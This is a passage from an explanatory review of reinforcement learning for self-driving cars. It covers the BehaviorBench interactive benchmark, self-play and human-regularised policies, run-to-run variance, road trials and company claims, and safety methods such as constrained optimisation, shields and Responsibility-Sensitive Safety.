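Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench to test the third kind of shift, in which other road users behave differently. It runs in PufferDrive and starts from recordings in the validation part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The team gave each recording an interactivity score:

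S = λ Σᵢ wᵢ min(cᵢ/τᵢ, 1)

Each cᵢ measures one kind of difficulty, wᵢ is its weight, and τᵢ is the level at which it counts in full:

| Measured in the recording | Weight | Counts in full at |
|---|---|---|
| Road users whose paths cross the car's path | 0.30 | 4 |
| Time steps with less than 3 seconds to a collision | 0.20 | 60 |
| Changes in acceleration, weighted by closeness to others | 0.15 | 60 |
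| Changes in steering, weighted by closeness to others | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Road users within 40 metres at the start | 0.10 | 10 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.10 | 100 |

The factor λ is 1 if the car has to turn or change lanes and 0.5 otherwise. For example, a car might turn across the paths of two road users, spend 30 steps close to a collision, reach half the threshold for acceleration and for steering, and start among ten others with its goal 50 metres away. Its score would be 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.075 + 0.075 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.55. If it drove straight and the other values stayed the same, it would score 0.275. The 1,000 highest-scoring recordings form the Interactive1k test, and 1,000 random ones form Random1k.

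The planner under test drives one car, and one of these models drives the other vehicles:

- IDM
- a self-play PPO policy with a simple reward for reaching the goal and penalties for crashing or leaving the road
- SMART, a network that learned to imitate recorded traffic
- replayed recordings
- a reward-conditioned self-play policy in an aggressive, normal or cautious style, or a mixture of the three

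The benchmark score for each scenario is

(no at-fault collision) × (stayed on the road) × (reached the goal) × (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × alignment + 0.3 × centring)

The first three factors are 0 or 1, so any one failure makes the score zero. Alignment is the share of time that the car points within 15 degrees of the lane's direction, and centring measures how close the car stays to the middle of the lane. Hard acceleration and sudden changes in acceleration reduce comfort. The scenarios have no working traffic lights or stop signs.

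### Safe among its own copies

Distelzweig and colleagues trained the simple self-play policy for 100 billion steps, or about 317 years of driving. Throughout training, it almost never caused a collision when copies of itself drove the other vehicles. Among IDM vehicles, its collision rate was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve with more training. The gap was even larger for a second policy with a more detailed reward that included comfort and lane keeping.

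The next table gives results on Interactive1k for this policy and for PDM, the rule-based planner that does well on nuPlan. It also includes a hybrid that Distelzweig and colleagues made from the two. Each cell gives the share of scenarios with an at-fault collision, then the share in which the car reached its goal.

| Other vehicles | Self-play policy | PDM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 0.5% / 96.9% | 0.9% / 30.6% | 0.9% / 84.9% |
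| Aggressive | 0.9% / 96.2% | 0.6% / 35.2% | 0.2% / 82.4% |
| IDM | 4.0% / 80.2% | 1.7% / 24.8% | 0.5% / 66.7% |
| SMART | 4.6% / 81.5% | 1.0% / 31.3% | 2.9% / 75.4% |
| Cautious | 5.9% / 76.0% | 1.0% / 17.2% | 1.7% / 67.2% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% / 63.7% | 3.1% / 21.2% | 14.6% / 57.3% |

The self-play policy had more trouble with cautious drivers than with aggressive ones. This may be because the copies it trained with also drove assertively, so it rarely encountered a car that hesitated. Replayed vehicles cannot react, so the 21.2% partly measures how often the policy relies on others to get out of its way.

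PDM's low collision rates are less impressive given how seldom it reached its goals. It cannot change lanes, and the selection formula favours scenarios that require a lane change or a turn. Among IDM vehicles, PDM had about seven at-fault collisions for every 100 goals it reached, and the self-play policy had five. But among replayed vehicles, PDM had 15 and the self-play policy had 33.

PDM generates 15 versions of an IDM drive at different speeds, predicts that all other road users will keep a constant velocity, and picks the version with the best score. With IDM traffic, it scores 92.1 on Val14 but only 24.0 on Interactive1k. The scoring rules differ, but a planner that cannot change lanes would be unlikely to get so close to a perfect score on Val14 if the test often required negotiation. The self-play policy scored only 67.2 on Val14, mostly because it drove uncomfortably and left little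 time to collision.

### Combining rules with the learned policy

In the hybrid planner, PDM drives as long as at least one of its 15 options has a score above zero. If all of them would crash, leave the road or make no progress, the self-play policy takes over. The planner then simulates each of the policy's eight most likely actions for one second and executes the one with the best predicted outcome. In nuPlan, which is too slow for these simulations, the planner uses the policy's most likely action.

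The hybrid had the best score in every kind of traffic on both Interactive1k and Random1k, except among copies of the self-play policy on Interactive1k, where that policy was 0.2 points ahead. With IDM traffic, the hybrid scored 48.5 on Interactive1k, just above the self-play policy's 46.7, and 65.8 on Random1k, compared with 63.7 for PDM. Its gains were small on Val14, where it scored 92.5, and on InterPlan, where it scored 43.2 and PDM scored 41.7.

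The hybrid does better on BehaviorBench partly because it chooses among actions using the benchmark's own scoring formula. It also predicts the consequences of its actions while driving, so it is no longer purely model-free. It is still unsafe around vehicles that do not react, with at-fault collisions in 14.6% of scenarios.

Distelzweig and colleagues do not conclude that self-play must fail in this way. They call GIGAFLOW's reward conditioning highly effective, though they object that it needed an enormous amount of driving and that somebody still has to choose the range of reward weights. BehaviorBench uses reward-conditioned policies as traffic, but its main results do not include one as the planner. The comparison therefore shows a weakness of self-play with a fixed reward, and does not show how much conditioning would help in the same test.

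Another option is self-play, in which a policy trains with copies of itself. *DriveZero* compared its privileged teacher, which trained alone among replayed and IDM vehicles, with versions that also trained with up to ten copies of themselves. The self-play versions received twice as many training updates but did not consistently perform better across six closed-loop tests. For benchmarks with replayed or IDM traffic, training with that traffic may matter more than self-play.

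### Conventions that people do not share

A reward for arriving without a collision does not favour one driving convention over another, so self-play can settle on a convention that people do not share. For example, Sisask and colleagues observed Tartu cars giving way on the main road.

The reward can also fail to specify ordinary driving habits. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* points out that a car rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Discounting adds an incentive to hurry, whereas people usually want to arrive on time rather than as fast as possible.

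Researchers therefore combine reinforcement learning with human driving data. Lu and colleagues did so in 2022 in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, where reinforcement learning made an imitation-trained policy more robust in difficult scenarios. Human recordings usually remain the main source of training in such hybrids. *Human-regularised PPO*, which Cornelisse and Vinitsky introduced in 2024, reverses the balance. Self-play provides most of the experience, and a second policy, trained to copy people, acts as an anchor. Training maximises

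J(θ) = J_PPO(θ) − λ E[D_KL(τ(· | o) ‖ π(· | o; θ))]

Here J_PPO is the usual PPO objective, τ is the anchor, π is the policy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D_KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σₐ τ(a) log[τ(a)/π(a)]

If the anchor gives way 90% of the time at a junction, the penalty is zero for a policy that does the same. The penalty rises to 0.37 if the policy gives way 50% of the time, and to 1.76 if it gives way 10% of the time. The policy can still depart from human habits, but only where the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

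The 2024 work used a slow simulator and trained for only 140 million steps in 200 scenarios. *SPACeR* trained for a billion steps and used a much larger imitation model as the anchor. The anchor receives the whole scene as input, while the driving policy receives only its own surroundings. *SPACeR* also rewards the policy for actions that are likely under the anchor. On Waymo's realism test, it scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain PPO and 0.716 for a baseline that appears to be human-regularised PPO. The imitation model scored 0.766 but ran about a tenth as fast.

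A little human driving data can greatly reduce at-fault collisions. *Human-like autonomy* trained an anchor on 30 minutes of human driving and then ran 20 billion steps of self-play. Among replayed human drivers, the anchored policy had at-fault collisions in 0.7% of scenarios, compared with 2.1% for the unanchored policy. Three hours of data gave 0.6% and 30 hours gave 0.8%, so more data made little difference. Severe collisions, in which the impact changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, fell from about 23% of at-fault collisions to 2%. The anchored policy took 64 steps to finish an average drive instead of 38, kept longer gaps and gave way more often at junctions.

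Despite the improvement, the car left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenarios, the at-fault collision rate was still 2.1% to 2.8%. All these tests replayed recorded human drivers, so the results measure whether the car fits in with what people had already done, not how people would respond to it.

Realistic driving is not necessarily safe. An imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings had a higher realism score than the anchored policy (0.755 against 0.725), but it caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios with replayed traffic and in 6.1% when it drove every vehicle. Policies that the team trained among replayed drivers caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenarios with replayed traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. This matches the pattern in BehaviorBench, where a policy did best in familiar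 traffic.

### How much scores vary by chance

Two training runs with identical settings can produce policies that drive very differently. Each run starts from a random *seed*, which determines the network's initial weights, the actions the policy tries and often the traffic it meets. Jaeger and colleagues trained most of their CARLA policies with five seeds and tested each policy three times. Roach's score on Longest6 v2 had a standard deviation of 14 points between seeds with its original settings, and 7 with better PPO settings.

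Suppose a researcher trains one policy with each of two equally good methods, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 7 points. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of 7 × √2 ≈ 9.9 points. Nearly a third of the time, one method will outscore the other by about 10 points or more by chance.

Averaging several runs helps. With five runs each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(7²/5 + 7²/5) ≈ 4.4 points. The same calculation, applied to Jaeger and colleagues' results, separates their strong claims from their weak ones:

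| Comparison on Longest6 v2 | Difference | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL's reward against Roach's, each with its better batch size | 4 | 3.4 |
| Better PPO settings for Roach | 12 | 7.0 |
| Full CaRL against the original Roach | 42 | 6.4 |

Chance could easily explain the first difference and might explain the second, but it cannot plausibly explain the third. CaRL's 2-point lead over the imitation planner PlanT is also too small to show which is better, since CaRL's own runs varied by 2 points.

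Many driving papers report a single trained policy, which makes small leads on a benchmark hard to trust. The self-play policy in BehaviorBench beat PDM on InterPlan by 0.4 points, but one of the 80 scenes can change the score by 1.25 points. The evidence is stronger that the policy drives worse in unfamiliar traffic. On Interactive1k, it caused about 40 collisions when driving among IDM vehicles and five when driving among copies of itself. This gap appeared with both rewards and at every stage of training that Distelzweig and colleagues tested.

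## What has happened on real roads?

Reward-trained policies have driven real cars, but the early road studies used short routes and had a safety driver ready to take over. At least three companies now say they use reinforcement learning to develop cars for public roads. They combine it with human driving data or separate safety checks, and they publish little about how much it contributes.

### Learning in the car itself

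Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a policy on a real car, starting from random weights. The team, from the British start-up Wayve, fitted motors to a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, so a computer could work the brake and steering. The network received the image from one roof camera, the car's speed and its steering angle, and output a steering angle and a target speed. A computer in the car did all the training.

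The algorithm was DDPG with prioritised replay. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control, so training required no map of the road or measurement of the car's position in its lane. Without discounting, the return would measure the distance driven before an intervention, but the discount factor was 0.9, which gives an effective horizon of ten steps. At ten decisions a second and the experiment's top speed of 10 km/h, ten steps cover less than three metres of road, which was enough for following a lane.

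Training repeated a short cycle:

1. The car drove with random noise added to its commands until the safety driver took over or the speed passed 10 km/h.
2. The driver returned the car to the middle of the lane, which took about 10 seconds.
3. Meanwhile, the computer made 250 updates to the network, each using 64 remembered steps. This took about 25 seconds.

The steering noise had to suit both the safety driver and the algorithm, because larger swings of the wheel gave the network more varied experience but were harder for the driver to anticipate. The driver could delete an episode that ended for an unrelated reason, such as another motorist wanting to use the road.

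One version of the policy learned directly from camera images, and another first compressed them with a variational autoencoder. The team compared both with two untrained policies on a 250-metre stretch of private road:

| Policy | Training | Interventions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Random commands | None | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 |
| DDPG from camera images | 35 episodes, 299 m, 37 minutes | 1 |
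| DDPG from compressed images | 11 episodes, 196 m, 15 minutes | 0 |

The best version needed only 196 metres of driving, which takes 70 seconds at 10 km/h. But the car only had to follow a lane on the same road where it had trained, and the team had already tuned the training settings in a simulator. The table also shows the best result for each version. One clean run over 250 metres is weak evidence of reliability, since a car that needed help every 83 metres on average would still have a 5% chance of completing it without help.

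Kendall and colleagues point out two problems with their reward. As the policy improves, the driver intervenes less often, so the policy has less to learn from. The reward also ignores the destination, so a car could learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain. Toromanoff and colleagues doubted that the autoencoder would preserve traffic lights well enough for city driving. Safety is also an obstacle because the driver has to catch every mistake the policy makes while learning, which is manageable at 10 km/h on a private road but much harder among pedestrians and other cars.

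Wayve later turned to model-based reinforcement learning. Packt Hub reports that the company trained a car "in its imagination", using a network that had learned from recorded driving to predict what would happen next. The recordings came from sunny days in Cambridge, but the car could also drive in the rain.

### Learning in CARLA, then driving a real car

In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (2019), Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues trained driving policies in the CARLA simulator and then ran them in a full-size car. They used PPO to train a network that controlled only the steering, while a separate controller held a constant speed. The network received a 134 × 84 pixel image from one front camera, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command such as "turn left". It also received a version of the image that labelled each pixel as road, road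 marking or anything else. A separate segmentation network produced these labels and was the only part of the system trained on real images.

The simulated streets had no moving cars or pedestrians. The policy earned reward for following a reference path, and the episode ended if the car hit something or strayed more than 5 metres from the path. Each policy trained for roughly eight days on about 100 million frames, or 115 days of driving.

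The team then tested ten versions in more than 400 drives on nine real routes totaling about 2.5 km. The car drove at 15 to 30 km/h, made turns, and entered and left an overpass. According to the developers' announcement, *deepsense.ai and Volkswagen deliver the breakthrough in autonomous car research*, the drives took place at Volkswagen's testing facility. Other vehicles and pedestrians were on the routes, and the safety driver took over whenever a situation looked risky. The training maps included copies of about half of the test routes.

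The main measure was the share of the distance that the car drove without the safety driver's help. The versions compared as follows:

| Version | Result on the road |
|---|---|
| Standard: continuous steering, many image variations | Very good |
| Fewer image variations | Worst of the ten |
| Steering from a list of 23 angles | Bad, with severe weaving |
| Same list, with regularisation | Much better, with almost no weaving |
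| Continuous steering, with regularisation | Slightly better than standard |
| Pixel labels only, no camera image | Slightly worse than standard |
| Choosing a point to drive towards | Better at turns |
| Also learning to estimate distances | No better than standard |
| Randomised vehicle behaviour | Disappointing |
| Randomised vehicle behaviour, with memory | Slightly worse again |

*Regularisation* here means a penalty on large network weights, which discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely. Regularisation may not be the only reason the weaving stopped, because the team also trained that policy for longer and cut its entropy bonus to a tenth.

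The measure depended partly on how much traffic happened to be on the road during each drive, because the policies had never trained with other road users and the safety driver had to deal with them. Osiński and colleagues describe the results as noisy and hesitate to draw firm conclusions.

They also found that, among the policies that drove reasonably well, a higher score in CARLA did not reliably mean better driving in the real car. A simple open-loop test was a better guide. On seven of the routes, the team compared each policy's steering with a human driver's, frame by frame, and the policies with smaller errors generally needed less help on the road. The relationship was statistically weak, but it suggests that testing on real images can reveal problems that a closed-loop test in a simulator misses.

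### What differs between a simulator and a car

The usual remedy for these differences is *domain randomisation*, which means training in many versions of the simulator instead of one. If ξ stands for all the settings that vary, such as the weather and the grip of the road, training maximises

J(θ) = E_ξ[E(G | θ, ξ)]

The inner average is the policy's expected return under one combination of settings, and the outer average runs over all combinations. Researchers hope the real car will behave like one of them, or at least fall between them. *Automatic domain randomisation* starts with a single fixed version of the simulation and adds variation as the policy improves. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes both methods but notes that autonomous driving had no common solution at the time.

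**Sensors.** A real camera produces noise, glare and textures that a simulator does not reproduce exactly. Osiński and colleagues used ten kinds of weather and two levels of graphics quality, and altered the images with noise, blur, brightness changes and blanked-out patches. The policy trained with fewer variations learned faster in simulation but did worse in an unfamiliar simulated town and on the road.

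Randomisation helps only with features that researchers choose to vary. The first two CARLA towns have only double-line road markings, and policies trained there did not respond to single lines in real footage. Varying blur or rain would not have fixed this, so the team had to add maps with single lines.

**Vehicle dynamics.** A real car may turn or brake more or less sharply than the simulated one. Engineers can measure the real car and copy its behaviour in the simulator, which is called *system identification*, or they can randomise the simulated car's behaviour. Sisask and colleagues randomised it by multiplying each steering and acceleration command by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1 that was hidden from the policy. A command for 10 degrees of steering turned the wheels by between 9 and 11 degrees, so the policy had to correct its steering based on how the car responded.

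The evidence on this kind of randomisation is mixed. The Tartu policies needed it in CARLA, but Osiński and colleagues' standard policy drove the real car better without it. They had already copied the car's maximum steering angle into the simulator, so their policy may have needed less variation. They suggest that their random ranges may not have matched the real car. They expected memory to help, because a policy with memory could use its recent commands and their effects to infer how the car responds. However, the version with memory did slightly worse.

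A real car takes time to process an image and turn the wheels. At 30 km/h, it travels 1.7 metres during a 0.2-second delay. A policy trained without delay may steer further before its first command takes effect, then overshoot, which makes the car weave. Osiński and colleagues measured how long the real car took to respond to a steering command and set the same delay in CARLA. In their tests of randomised vehicle behaviour, they also drew a new delay between observation and action for each episode.

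Varying the images and steering in simulation does not teach a policy how to behave around other road users, such as cyclists. Osiński and colleagues relied on the safety driver to deal with them. Self-play with varied rewards also randomises the traffic, but the simulated drivers may still not follow human driving conventions.

Better transfer does not remove errors in the reward. On one of Osiński and colleagues' training routes, the reference path joined checkpoints with straight lines, and one of these lines cut across a kerb on a bend. The team noticed only when the real car drove over the kerb, as the policy had learned to do in simulation.

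### What companies say about their cars

Waymo operates driverless cars and says it trains them partly with reinforcement learning. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a training loop with three parts. The Driver acts in a simulated scene, the Simulator computes what happens next, and the Critic evaluates the driving. The Driver receives rewards or penalties for its actions. Engineers also train smaller networks to copy the large ones, which run too slowly for use in a car.

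In a second loop, the Critic flags poor driving in recordings from the road, the system generates a better alternative, and the Driver trains on it. Waymo also relied heavily on human driving data in the past. The company does not name its reinforcement learning algorithm, publish the reward or report how well the Driver performs without this stage. The Driver also predicts what other road users will do, so the complete system is not purely model-free even if its reinforcement learning is.

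Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that without a good Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". But the Driver, Simulator and Critic all come from the same underlying model. An error in that model could lead the Simulator to portray a situation wrongly and the Critic to approve the wrong response. A separate validation layer in the car checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer independent and says it uses reinforcement learning too. However, in the 2025 account, one decoder produces both the planned paths and signals for validating them, so the Driver and the validation layer may still share some errors.

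Tesla mentions reinforcement learning in the release notes for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance system. The notes for version 14.3, as relayed in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), list an upgrade to the "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage" of training. According to TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update*, Tesla used reinforcement learning on difficult traffic-light examples from its customers' cars. It also used it to improve the response to small animals, with harder examples and added rewards for "proactive safety". The notes for version 14.3.4, in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), repeat the line about the upgrade word for word, so they are not clear evidence of a second upgrade.

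Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page supporting the company's request for exemptions from European rules, instead describes the core of the system as a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. That description does not mention reinforcement learning. The two accounts are compatible if Tesla trains by imitation first and then corrects the policy with reward, as Gao and colleagues did in rebuilt scenes. Tesla does not explain the reward or the algorithm in either account. The system is also supervised, so the human driver has to watch the road and remains responsible.

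**Mobileye**, which supplies driving systems to car makers, makes the strongest claim about self-play. Its *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes Artificial Community Intelligence (ACI), a self-play method for training the driving policy. ACI places simulated cars, buses and pedestrians on maps of real roads and, like GIGAFLOW, does not use realistic images. According to TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, called the idea "fully productized".

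Mobileye claims that ACI can generate billions of hours of driving overnight. One billion hours is about 12 times GIGAFLOW's entire training run. At GIGAFLOW's speed, generating that much in ten hours would take roughly 2,300 graphics processors, so the claim is plausible for a large company. However, Mobileye gives no test results for ACI and does not identify any cars on the road that use it. The company also relies on formal safety layers for safety-critical control.

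None of these studies or company statements shows a policy trained only by reward driving unsupervised in a city. The closest examples are Waymo's cars and the policy trained by Kendall and colleagues. Waymo's cars have no human driver, but their training also uses recorded driving. Kendall and colleagues' policy learned to drive from reward alone, but it followed one lane at up to 10 km/h with a safety driver. Companies may have unpublished results, so the public evidence doesn't prove that nobody has done it.

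This work also provides no published road results for self-play. Rowe and colleagues adapted their self-play policy to real camera images but evaluated it on benchmarks, not in a car. When Sisask and colleagues in Tartu published their results in 2026, a road test was still a goal, but they had already adapted the training to the car they hope to use. That car's perception system does not distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, so the simulation does not label them for the policy either, and the policy has to infer which is which from each object's size and speed.

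## Can a learned driving policy be given a safety guarantee?

A learned driving policy can be given a conditional safety guarantee. Training reduces the risk of a crash but does not eliminate it, so the guarantee usually comes from a separate component that restricts the policy's actions. A proof can then rule out certain collisions, provided that the sensors, brakes and other drivers behave as assumed.

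### Why rare crashes are hard to learn from

A policy that maximises average reward will accept a small risk of crashing if the risky driving brings enough reward. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues against fixing this with a larger crash penalty, because that makes the training signal extremely noisy.

Their example is overtaking. A drive without a crash has a return G between −1 and 1, depending on how well the overtaking goes, and a drive with a crash has a return of −K. If crashes have probability p, they lower the average return by pK. Suppose an aggressive policy overtakes more often than a cautious policy that never crashes, and its average return is 1 higher before crashes are counted. Training favours the cautious policy only if pK is greater than 1, so K must exceed 1/p.

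Two bounds give the variance of the return. Crashes alone contribute pK² to the average of G², and the average of G cannot be further from zero than pK + (1 − p). Therefore

Var(G) = E[G²] − (E[G])² ≥ pK² − (pK + 1 − p)²

With K = 1/p, the right-hand side is 1/p − (2 − p)², which is about 1/p when p is small.

If p is one in a million, K has to be about a million. The variance of the return is then also about a million and its standard deviation about 1,000, although nearly every return lies between −1 and 1. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.1 takes (1,000/0.1)² = 100 million drives, about 100 of which end in a crash. A drive in the paper's test scenario lasts roughly 250 steps, so the estimate takes 25 billion steps, as many as Rowe and colleagues used to train their privileged teacher. It also applies only to the current policy, which the next training update would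 change.

A PPO batch of 524,288 steps would hold about 2,100 such drives, so only one batch in 480 would contain a crash. Subtracting a baseline does not fix this because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, the baseline becomes just as hard to estimate.

The size of the problem depends on how much reward the policy gains by taking the risk. If waiting for a safer gap reduces the reward by only 0.01, a penalty of 10,000 is enough, and the variance falls to about 100. An untrained policy also crashes often, so its critic can learn which situations are dangerous long before crashes become rare. GIGAFLOW's 3 million km between incidents shows that reward training can reach very low crash rates, at least in its own simulator. But a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of crashing has to drive a million times, on average, to produce one crash to learn from.

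### Warning signals and staged danger

Penalising near misses gives the policy more frequent feedback. Suppose one drive in 1,000 includes a near miss, and one near miss in 1,000 becomes a crash. A penalty of 1,000 for each near miss lowers the average return by 1, as before, but the variance falls from a million to about 1,000.

An extra penalty for near misses works only if avoiding them also avoids crashes. In a later paper, the same three researchers doubt that "almost an accident" predicts real accidents in the difficult rare cases. When a child runs out from behind a van, there may be no warning sign to penalize. Like other reward hints, the penalty can also change which way of driving gets the most reward.

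Another remedy is to train on dangerous scenes more often than they occur. Suppose all crashes happen in scenes that occur in one drive in 10,000, and the car crashes in 1% of those drives. A simulator could include these scenes in half of all training drives and multiply the returns from those drives by 0.0002 to correct for the change. A crash then counts as −200 and happens once in 200 drives, so the variance falls from a million to roughly 200.

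Oversampling dangerous scenes makes known dangers much easier to learn but unknown ones slightly harder. Correcting for the oversampling requires knowing which scenes are dangerous and how common they are on real roads. If a crash happens in a scene that nobody listed, the policy encounters that scene half as often in training as before, and each occurrence counts twice as much.

### Limits on average cost

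A *constrained Markov decision process* separates safety from reward. Each step has a cost cₜ, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and training solves

maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected discounted sum of the costs, and d is the limit on J_C. This formulation does not require the designer to decide how many metres of progress a collision is worth.

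*Lagrangian training* turns the limit back into a penalty that adjusts itself. The policy maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), while the multiplier λ follows

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per drive, the policy has 0.03, λ is 5 and η is 100. The multiplier rises to 7, so each collision now costs 7 instead of 5. If collisions fall below the limit, λ falls too.

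Constraining the crash rate does not avoid the rare-crash problem. If the limit d is one crash in a million drives and risky driving earns 1 more reward per drive, the penalty weight λ has to grow to about a million, which brings back the original variance. The algorithm also has to estimate the crash rate J_C from sampled drives. At one crash per million drives, a sample of 10,000 drives would contain no crash 99% of the time, and the algorithm would then reduce the penalty.

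*Constrained policy optimisation*, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the cost limit d within each update. It estimates how small changes in the policy would affect reward and cost, then picks the one with the highest estimated reward that keeps estimated cost below d. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies keeps the change small enough for the estimates to remain useful. If the policy already exceeds the cost limit, the update only reduces cost. The theory bounds how far an update can overshoot the cost limit, but the practical algorithm relies on approximations and sampled driving.

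Even a perfectly enforced limit on the average does not protect a particular trip. With d = 0.001 and no discounting, a fleet could make a million trips, crash 1,000 times and stay within the limit. The policy could also crash every time it reached one unusual junction, as long as only one trip in 1,000 went there. Discounting weakens the limit further, because later crashes count for less.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* that safety limits applied on average can still permit violations, especially early in training or when conditions change. A stronger requirement applies the limit in every state, which usually means checking each action before the car executes it.

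### Moving the safety rules outside the network

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua concluded in 2016 that hard safety rules should not be learned. Their network chooses a target speed, a position across the lanes and, for each nearby vehicle, whether to give way, go first or keep clear. A hand-written planner then looks for a path that fits these choices, rejecting any that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time.

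They tried the design on a double merge, where vehicles from both sides have to cross into each other's lanes. They describe the experiment as a demonstration, not a reproducible test, and report no crash rates. The planner's paths covered only one second, but in their example, a car travelling at 16 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs two seconds and 16 metres to stop. A collision-free path can therefore end where a collision is unavoidable.

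### Shields

A shield looks further ahead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute in advance which actions could lead to a violation, however far in the future. The method has four steps:

1. Engineers write the safety rule in a formal language that a computer can check, such as "never enter a cell occupied by a vehicle".
2. They write a coarse model of the surroundings, called an *abstraction*, which includes everything that might happen after each action.
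3. An algorithm treats driving as a game in which the surroundings try to force a violation. It removes every state from which they could succeed, and the states that remain form the *winning region*.
4. On the road, the shield allows only actions that keep the car in the winning region whatever happens next.

Suppose a car moves along a row of cells towards a parked van. At each step it can raise its speed by one cell per step, keep it or lower it by one, and then it moves at the new speed. It is travelling at two cells per step, with four free cells ahead:

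| Action | New speed | Free cells after moving | Free cells needed to stop | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 3 | 1 | 3 | No |
| Keep speed | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Brake | 1 | 3 | 0 | Yes |

Accelerating would not hit the van on this step, but no later braking could prevent the crash. The shield therefore blocks it now.

The shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from, or it can check the policy's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement also works with a network that has finished training. During training, the algorithm can penalize the network for each unsafe proposal, or assign the proposed action the reward that the replacement earned. Neither approach guarantees that the network stops proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

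The proof depends only on the abstraction, not on what the network has learned. If something happens that the abstraction excludes, such as the van reversing, the guarantee no longer applies. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if something the abstraction allows could turn that action into a violation. A shield built on a very cautious abstraction can still block most useful actions.

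In a city, the main obstacle is the size of the game. If 20 nearby vehicles can each have 1,000 combinations of position and speed, the game has 10⁶⁰ joint states for those vehicles alone. Practical driving shields therefore use formulas that deal with one vehicle at a time.

### A formula for following distance

The best-known set of such formulas is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) designed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* to ensure that a car never causes a collision. RSS doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop others from driving into it.

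RSS turns five rules into mathematics. A car should not hit the vehicle in front, cut in recklessly or take right of way that others have not given. It should be careful where visibility is poor, and it should avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, the minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is

d_min = v_r t + ½at² + (v_r + at)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

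or zero if this is negative. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to B. The rear car takes time t to react, may accelerate at up to a in the meantime, and then brakes at b or more.

Suppose both cars travel at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². During the reaction time, the rear car covers 7 + 0.4 = 7.4 metres and speeds up to 15.5 m/s. It then needs another 15.5²/8 = 30 metres to stop. The front car stops in 14²/16 = 12.3 metres. The gap therefore has to be 7.4 + 30 − 12.3 ≈ 25 metres, or 1.8 seconds of driving at 14 m/s.

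Within that distance, the rear car must make a *proper response*. It may accelerate up to the limit during the reaction time, but must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the gap is too small. The proof is by induction. The drive starts with a safe gap, the formula leaves enough room for the proper response whenever the gap becomes unsafe, and the response ends with the gap safe or the car stationary. The rear car cannot hit the vehicle in front during any of these stages.

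*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains how the rule extends to several lanes. A situation is dangerous only if two vehicles are too close both along the road and across it, so a car alongside in the next lane is not automatically dangerous.

RSS also avoids having to solve the enormous game that a general shield would need. For each nearby vehicle, the computer calculates the highest acceleration the rules allow, then uses the lowest of these values. This works because the front car never has to speed up for a vehicle behind it. If it did, it could have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time.

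A reinforcement learner could drive freely under RSS until one of its actions broke a limit. The guarantee makes the ride somewhat less comfortable, since proper responses "may be quite harsh" (*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, 2022).

### Safe braking sets at junctions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff built a similar check into PPO and tested it on recorded city traffic. Their policy chooses from 63 manoeuvres, which combine three lane choices, three directions at the next junction and seven accelerations. A conventional planner turns each manoeuvre into a path.

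The safety layer then adds an emergency ending to each path. The car either brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops, or accelerates out of the junction and then brakes. The layer allows a manoeuvre only if the whole path, including its ending, passes two checks:

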